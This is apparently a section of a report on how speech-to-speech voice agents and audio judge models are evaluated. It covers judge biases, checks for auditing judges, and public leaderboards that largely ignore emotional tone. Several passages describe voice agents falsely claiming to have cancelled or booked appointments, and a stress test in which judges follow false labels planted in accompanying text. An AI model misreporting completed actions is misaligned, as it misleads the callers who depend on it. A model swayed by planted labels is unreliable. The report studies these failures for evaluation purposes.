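In the emotion results reported earlier, judges on average slightly favoured happy voices, but listeners did not. Those averages combine both presentation orders. The preference for an emotional clip over a neutral one differed between the two orders by about 80 percentage points for UniSRM, a judge trained to assess speech, and by 68 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaging prevents a preference for one position from being mistaken for a preference for an emotion, but it also pulls the result towards 50%, so a real preference may be stronger than the average suggests.

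Pointwise scores can hide such biases. When the researchers added a second of silence at both ends of a clip, UniSRM gave the same score in 86% of cases, but in direct comparisons the padded clip won only 6.9% of the time.

A judge's written explanation does not always reveal what influenced it. In the loudness test, UniSRM's explanations never used "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and all of them used general terms such as "prosody" or "naturalness". When SpeechJudge-GRM compared a neutral and a sad reading by the same person, it gave the neutral one 9 out of 10 and the sad one 2, describing the sad reading as slow, flat and robotic. It had detected real differences in the sound but treated sadness as a defect. A judge that does this will penalize an appropriately sad voice in a reply to the woman whose dog has died.

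### When neither clip is better

Many pairs of clips have no winner, and a judge should be able to recognize that. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 5,175 pairs of human recordings. For each pair, the judge either picks the clip that better fits a target style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender, or calls a tie. Six people who rated 250 of the pairs averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.2% for Kimi-Audio and 46.4% for GPT-4o Audio.

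The judges did especially badly on ties:

| Judge | Style, one better | Style, tie | Emphasis, one better | Emphasis, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 18.0% | 82.3% | 19.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 81.0% | 10.7% | 79.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 69.0% | 3.8% | 74.5% | 15.3% |
| SpeechJudge-7B | 63.4% | 1.7% | 63.0% | 4.7% |

When both clips had the requested style, or neither did, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually picked a winner. Adding a tie option to a benchmark such as *S2S-Arena* would therefore not be enough to stop such a judge from favoring one of two replies that both ignore the instruction.

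Jeon and colleagues also compared pairs that use the same sentence with pairs that use different ones. On style, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% when the sentences were the same and 36.6% when they differed, while people scored about 86% and 85%. The researchers conclude that judges rely too much on the words when rating style.

Ties may explain most of that gap. The published averages imply that only about a quarter of the style pairs use the same sentence. Gemini scored 83.8% on these, compared with 79.0% on all pairs with a winner, and correctly identified only 18.0% of ties, so few of the same-sentence pairs are likely to be ties. If none are, its accuracy on different-sentence pairs with a winner would be about 74%, and changing the words would lower its accuracy by about 10 points instead of 47. By the same calculation, GPT-4o Audio would do better with different sentences, at 72% compared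 with 66%.

On emphasis, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower when the two clips had the same sentence (43.5%) than when they had different ones (56.4%). Jeon and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in hearing stress on a single word, although an uneven share of ties could affect this comparison too. Pairs in which the same speaker stresses different words, with ties counted separately, would give better evidence of that difficulty. A model judging emphasis in the pharmacy's "white tablets tonight" would need to pass such a test.

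The order of the clips affected judgements here too. SpeechJudge-7B's accuracy was 29.4 points higher on average when the right answer came second, while Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first clip on every attribute. Jeon and colleagues also tried joining the clips, as *AudioJudge* recommends, and found no substantial difference in accuracy.

### Are the items fair to the judges?

Gemini 3 Pro's 65.3% on single remarks is slightly above the median of 63% for ordinary listeners. But ambiguous items don't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.1% when it judged directly and 78.4% when it named the emotion first, because the recordings, replies and answer key were the same in both cases. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why the judges scored close to chance on the conversations, where people scored about 90%.

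Testing people on single remarks may also underestimate their ability. Miller and colleagues didn't ask the students to name the emotion first or let them compare both recordings. With that help, people might improve as much as the Gemini models did. The replies seem clear enough, because even GPT-4o mini chose the right one 96.0% of the time when it had the emotion in writing. This suggests many students misheard the emotion or gave it too little weight, but only a separate perception task could confirm this.

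On attributes that don't depend on the listener, such as a speaker's age, a judge can be right when most listeners are wrong. Jeon and colleagues' raters scored only 52.7% on age and often disagreed with each other, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.5%. Whether a reply is comforting does depend on the listener, so when people split evenly on an item, there is little basis for treating one answer as correct. Evaluators who leave such items out should choose them before seeing the judges' results.

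### Checks to run before trusting a judge

The audits suggest seven checks. Each needs only a small set of items but should use the same prompt and audio format as the real evaluation.

| Check | Warning sign | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the words and replies fixed and change the user's tone, one recording at a time | The judge picks the same reply for both tones | Gemini 3 Pro matched 91.0% of remarks with both recordings but judged 65.3% correctly with one |
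| Ask for the emotion, then supply the correct emotion in writing | It passes both tasks but fails the full judgement | Gemini 3 Pro did this on 19% of remarks |
| Put false labels in any text that accompanies the audio | The verdict follows the label | Five of six judges fell to 10% or below on emotion |
| Swap the order of the clips | It names the same position twice | GPT-Audio did so for 97% of clean and noisy pairs |
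| Change the loudness, and separately the richness of the wording, when judging only the voice | The preferred clip changes | Judges chose richer wording 0.71 of the time, listeners 0.55 |
| Include pairs in which both clips are good or both are bad | It rarely calls a tie | Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 18.0% of ties on style |
| Give people the same items in the same format | People disagree with each other or with the answer key | The median person scored 63% on single remarks and 90% on conversations |

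Evaluators can easily fix some failures by setting all clips to the same loudness, trimming silence at the ends, and counting a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order of the clips. If a judge can name emotions but doesn't use them when choosing a reply, having it write down the emotion first may help. A judge that can't detect the emotion at all needs replacing, at least for questions about tone.

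A small sample can reveal that a judge always picks the second clip, but it can't show that a judge is good. When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points with 50 items and still about 5 points with 400. Evaluators also have to repeat the checks when the judge changes. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on single remarks but worse on conversations. These audits tested nothing newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

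## Listener preference and public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank speech-to-speech models by how often people prefer them, how often they complete a task, or a mixture of the two. Neither preference nor task completion is the same as emotional appropriateness. Suppose the woman whose dog has died calls two voice agents to cancel the vet appointment. The first consoles her gently and says it has cancelled the appointment, but never cancels it. The second cancels it and tells her so in the radio-advertisement voice. She will probably prefer the first call, at least until she learns that the appointment still stands, but only the second agent completed the task. Preference can also differ from appropriateness, since someone who likes lively voices may vote for one whatever the call is about.

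### Voice Showdown

Scale AI collects votes inside ChatLab, a platform where people talk to various models for their own purposes. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain that users get spoken replies from two unnamed models on fewer than 5% of voice prompts. The user must listen to at least three seconds of each reply, then pick one or answer that both are good or both are bad. According to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI* (2026), the conversation then continues with the chosen model, which gives people a reason to vote carefully.

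Users might recognise their current model by its voice, so the model uses a different voice during the comparison. The two models' voices are always the same gender. Neither reply starts until both models are ready, which prevents a faster model from winning on speed alone, though callers care about speed. Users also see a transcript of each reply, so their votes may partly reflect how it reads.

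The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

Scale fits the strengths to all the votes at once, so the order of the matches doesn't matter, as it does with the Elo updates in *S2S-Arena*. It then converts them to the familiar Elo scale, with Qwen3-Omni fixed at 1000. These are the speech-to-speech ratings of 18 March 2026, before and after a correction for the length and formatting of the replies:

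| System | Rating | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 1075 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 1102 |
| Grok Voice | 1024 | 1093 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1000 | 1000 |
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 1015 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 |

Users preferred longer replies, and correcting for this raises Grok Voice's rating by 69 points. The difference between two systems' ratings can also poorly predict how often one beats the other. GPT Realtime 1.5 is rated 42 points below its predecessor, which implies it should win about 44% of their matches, but it won only about a quarter.

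After voting, users can tick up to three reasons for disliking the losing model: it misheard them, its answer was insufficient, or it sounded worse. Mishearing accounted for 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's failures. One user reported that the model mistook a Nigerian language for incoherent speech and recommended mental health support. Someone who read only that reply might see this recognition error as a lack of tact.

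Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio tied for first place, and the matches it lost were mainly lost because of how it sounded. The percentages are shares of each model's losses, so they don't show which model has the worst voice. For example, if one model loses 40% of its matches and half of those losses are due to its voice, while another loses 60% and a third of those are due to its voice, both lose 20% of their matches because of voice.

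The reasons also change during a conversation. Insufficient content accounts for 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn on. The third reason, "sounded worse", could cover a robotic voice, a strange accent, a burst of static or a cheerful response to bad news, so the tally doesn't measure how often users objected to the emotion.

The choice of voice can matter more than the choice of model. In Scale's launch post, Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026), in *Voice Showdown*, report that one model's best voice wins 30 percentage points more often than its worst. If the two voices won 65% and 35% of their matches against the same opponents, the difference on the Elo scale would be

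$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.65}{0.35} - 400\log_{10}\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 215$$

The six models in the table are only 140 points apart. The comparison is rough, because the post doesn't give the number of votes for each voice, and picking out the best and worst voices exaggerates the difference if they received few votes. But each model's rating pools the votes for all its voices, so a company might raise a model's rating by withdrawing an unpopular voice, without making the model any better at adapting its tone to an upset caller.

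### The Speech Agent Arena

In Voice Showdown, people mostly chat or ask open questions, so it is often impossible to check whether the preferred model did what it was asked. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives callers a set task instead. Its *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes a round in which the caller plays a new patient booking a dental check-up. The caller asks for Tuesday at 9:30, takes the earliest available morning if that time is taken, and has the agent read the booking back. Participants, who are paid and screened, each make the same call to two models whose names are hidden, then choose one.

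In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the model has to use software tools, for example to check a calendar and book an appointment. The other 20 need only information from the model's instructions, such as a swimming pool's opening hours.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* uses language models to judge task success in the 15 tool scenarios. One judge reads the transcript and excludes calls in which the participant abandoned or changed the task. Another reads the record of tool calls and checks that the model took every required final action, with the right details and no unwanted extra actions. For example, if a caller accepts Wednesday at ten and the model books Thursday, the call fails even if the rest of it went well.

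The results for September 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, include these systems:

| System | Rank by preference | Elo rating | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | 1 | 1046 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 2 | 1014 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 3 | 1000 | 85.1% |
| ElevenLabs Agents (cascade) | 5 | 937 | 90.5% |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | 6 | 917 | 57.1% |
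| GPT-Realtime-2 (high) | 7 | 914 | 89.8% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 (high) | 9 | 908 | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 17 | 797 | 29.1% |

The ratings imply that participants would choose Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) over GPT-Realtime-2 (high) about 68% of the time, even though Gemini failed about a quarter of its tasks and GPT-Realtime-2 failed about a tenth. The gap in task success is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals do not overlap (69.4–79.2% for Gemini and 85.7–92.9% for GPT-Realtime-2). Across all 21 systems on the leaderboard, the rank correlation between preference and task success is only about 0.29.

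Some of this divergence arises because the overall preference rating covers all 35 scenarios, while task success covers only the 15 with tools. A model may gain votes for how it handles scenarios without tools, such as questions about yoga classes, which don't count toward task success. Artificial Analysis calculates separate preference ratings for the two kinds of scenario, and the rating for tool scenarios would be a fairer comparison with task success.

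Callers also can't see what happened in the booking system. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) notes that a conversation can sound as though the model completed the action when the final tool call failed. A participant who votes right after such a conversation has no reason to mark the model down, whereas a real patient would discover the failure on arriving at the dentist's.

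In the conversations that the company reviewed, highly preferred models tended to answer quickly, sound natural and produce few audio glitches. The company also found that listeners generally prefer models that start speaking sooner. One exception is the high setting of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which came second although it takes about three seconds to start speaking on the company's speed test.

### τ-Voice: the same jobs by text and by voice

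*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests how much harder a job is by voice by giving text and voice agents the same 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A simulated customer might want to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state and gives the customer the required information.

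GPT-5, working in text and reasoning before it answered, completed 85% of the tasks. Three voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, completed 31–51% when callers had American accents and the line was quiet. With varied accents, background noise and interruptions, they completed 26–38%.

Part of the gap comes from reasoning time rather than speech, because GPT-5 could think for as long as it needed. On the quiet line, the voice agents came close to text models that don't reason first. Mishearing also accounts for part of the loss. An agent that gets a customer's name wrong can't find the account, so everything that depends on the account fails. Accents lowered the success rate of xAI's agent by 38% relative to the quiet line, but hardly affected Google's.

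The results also show that an agent can complete tasks well and still behave poorly in conversation. xAI's agent completed the most tasks but had the highest interruption rate, at 84%. The conversational measures don't directly test manners either. In the jigsaw call, the customer says "Give me a moment" to someone else in the room, and Gemini Live replies, "Sure, take your time." Ray and colleagues count this as an error because the remark wasn't meant for the agent, but many callers would find the reply polite.

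The simulated customer receives the agent's transcript instead of its audio. This keeps transcription mistakes out of the results, but it also means the agent's voice can't affect them. An agent wouldn't lose points for a sneering tone or a mispronounced number.

### EVA-Bench and other languages

*EVA-Bench*, from the business software company ServiceNow, scores voice systems on experience as well as accuracy. In the paper, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier benchmarks didn't combine realistic simulated conversations with measures for the full range of voice-specific failures. None of the 12 systems they tested scored above 0.5 for both accuracy and experience on a first attempt. The systems were also inconsistent, which matters to a customer who calls only once. On accuracy, the median gap between the rate of succeeding at least once in several attempts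 and the rate of succeeding every time was 0.44.

Bogavelli announced an extension of EVA-Bench on 2 December in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an AI-written summary in French, the extension tests six systems on 213 business scenarios in nine languages. All six did worse than they did in English. On average, the first-attempt success rate was 17 points lower for accuracy and 11 points lower for experience. Accuracy fell by 35 points in Japanese and 26 in Korean, but by only 6 in German.

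Of 384 differences from English, 153 were significantly negative. If the languages were equal, chance alone would produce about ten at the usual 5% threshold. The English ranking of the systems also didn't hold in other languages, so a company that serves callers in Tokyo can't rely on it.

Voice Showdown found a related problem in real use, where GPT Realtime 1.5 answered about 20% of non-English prompts in English. Callers are unlikely to find such answers comforting, whatever the tone. The model also won fewer than half its matches in every language other than English.

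### What goes into the Speech to Speech Index

Artificial Analysis combines four equally weighted results into one index. The first is speech reasoning, tested with 1,000 spoken questions that have known answers, such as how many fruits are in a list of possessions. The second is the company's own run of τ-Voice. The other two, task success and an arena score, come from the Speech Agent Arena. The arena score is the percentage of matches that a model would be expected to win against an opponent rated 800, calculated from preferences with the Elo formula.

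Phonic 1 (high), for example, has an Elo rating of 1012, which gives an arena score of 77.2. Its other scores are 98.9 for reasoning, 79.9 for τ-Voice and 92.3 for task success, and the average of the four is 87.1.

No part of the index scores emotional fit. Tone can affect the index only through participants' votes, which make up a quarter of the total and also reflect everything else people like or dislike about a call. If a better voice raised Phonic 1's preference rating from 1012 to 1089, the highest in November, its index score would rise by only 1.7 points.

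The choice of components affects the ranking too. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in June with three equally weighted components: reasoning, τ-Voice and conversational dynamics. Conversational dynamics tests whether a model waits during a pause, takes its turn, handles interruptions and keeps talking when the user murmurs "mm-hmm". GPT-Realtime-2 (high) led that first version with 77.2. In August, the company added preference and then replaced conversational dynamics with task success, and the same model now scores 73.6.

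Under the June formula, Phonic 1 wouldn't be in the current index, because it has no score for conversational dynamics. Grok Voice 3.0 would lead with 89.0, and Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus would come fourth with 84.1. Under the current formula, Qwen scores 69.5 and comes 13th of 20, largely because participants in the arena didn't like it.

### Standings at the end of 2026

On 14 October, Riley (2026) reported for the technology site SiliconANGLE that Grok Voice 3.0 ranked above the models from OpenAI and Google. By 23 November, Phonic 1 was ahead of all three. These figures are from Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard:

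| System | Index | Reasoning | τ-Voice | Preference (Elo) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (high) | 87.1 | 98.9% | 79.9% | 1012 | 92.3% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 1059 | 94.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.2 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 1027 | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | 82.6 | 97.7% | 68.6% | 966 | 89.1% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 80.1 | 89.0% | 59.3% | 1037 | 90.9% |
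| Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 91.7% | 30.1% | 1074 | 93.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (high) | 73.6 | 96.6% | 39.8% | 920 | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | 64.2 | 71.3% | 26.2% | 1089 | 74.6% |

The leader on the index ranks seventh on preference, and the model listeners prefer most ranks 17th of 20 on the index. Phonic 1's lead over Grok Voice 3.0 is too small to mean much. In September, most preference ratings had a margin of error of about ±27 points, which alone amounts to about 0.7 points on the index.

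A model can do well on both preference and task success, as Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live do. But task success depends heavily on the kind of task. Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded in 93.2% of the arena's tasks but only 30.1% of those in τ-Voice, where a single call can combine several requests and the agent has to follow company rules.

The best τ-Voice score has risen from 52.1% in June to 79.9%, so voice agents have closed much of the gap to the 85% that GPT-5 achieved in text. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test and text models have improved too. Artificial Analysis also labels its November chart "τ-Voice 2.0", although GPT-Realtime-2 (high) has the same 39.8% score that it had on the first version in June. The company warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so buyers need to know which version a score comes from.

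A model's preference rating can change even when its task results don't. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus's rating rose from 699 in September to 798 in November, while its task success stayed at 77.8%. Only GPT-Realtime-1.5 has a fixed rating, set at 1000, and new opponents and votes can change every other model's rating. A company that advertises a 50-point gain therefore needs to show that both ratings come from the same day.

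Scale's other voice leaderboard, for Audio MultiChallenge, grades only text, so its standings are no guide to tone.

### Evaluators that take the recording

Companies can now also buy automatic scores for their own calls. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents*, published in November 2026, introduces four evaluators that score the recording of a whole conversation for task completion, groundedness (whether the agent's statements have support), customer satisfaction and coherence. Satisfaction includes helpfulness, completeness, clarity, resolution and adaptability. Tone isn't on that list, although the evaluators receive the audio.

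Microsoft tested the task-completion evaluator on more than 1,000 τ-Voice calls, with GPT-Realtime-1.5 as the judge. The judge's verdict matched the known outcome in 79.8% of cases when it had the recording and the tool-call log, and in 79.5% when it also had a transcript. Microsoft didn't report results with the transcript but no recording, so the test doesn't show whether the audio helped.

When Microsoft ran the evaluator twice on the same calls, 91.9% of the verdicts stayed the same. That consistency is good, but it also means the evaluator tends to repeat its mistakes. About 20% of its verdicts were wrong in each run and only 8.1% changed between runs, so roughly four in five of the first run's wrong verdicts must have been wrong again in the second. Taking a majority vote over several runs would therefore correct few errors.

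There is less evidence for the satisfaction scores. τ-Voice has no human ratings of satisfaction, so Microsoft compared the audio evaluator with a text evaluator that used a different judge. The two gave the same score out of five in 37.4% of calls and were within one point in 84.0%. Their rank correlation was 0.74, so they broadly agree on which calls went better. However, neither has been checked against ratings from real customers, and the callers were simulated.

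### Claims about tone

A preference table can support the claim that certain people chose one system more often than another in certain kinds of conversation, but not that the winner is more empathetic. The voters may have liked its speed, accent, longer answers or confident but false claim to have made a booking. Human listeners also share some of the biases that make automatic judges unreliable, such as preferring the louder of two otherwise identical clips.

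The arena's published examples also create little need for a model to adapt its tone. People booking a check-up, ordering two pizzas or asking about the price of yoga classes are rarely upset, and paid participants have nothing at stake. The published instructions for the dental receptionist include asking warmly how it can help, so a warm greeting there shows that the model followed an instruction.

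The simulated callers in Artificial Analysis's first version of τ-Voice come closer to testing emotion. One is a tense, impatient woman who sounds clipped and sarcastically polite. But the score depends on the database and what the agent told her, so an agent that angered her but processed the refund would still pass.

*Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* presents a benchmark of more than 40 voice models that tests whether they can recognise, produce and respond to what a transcript leaves out, including tone and emotion. Existing arenas could collect similar evidence from people with little extra work. Participants in the Speech Agent Arena already answer diagnostic questions after their two calls, separately from the vote. The arena could add a few scenarios in which the caller has had bad news, and ask whether each agent's voice suited the situation. This would give it a rating for tone that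 didn't depend on which agent booked the appointment.
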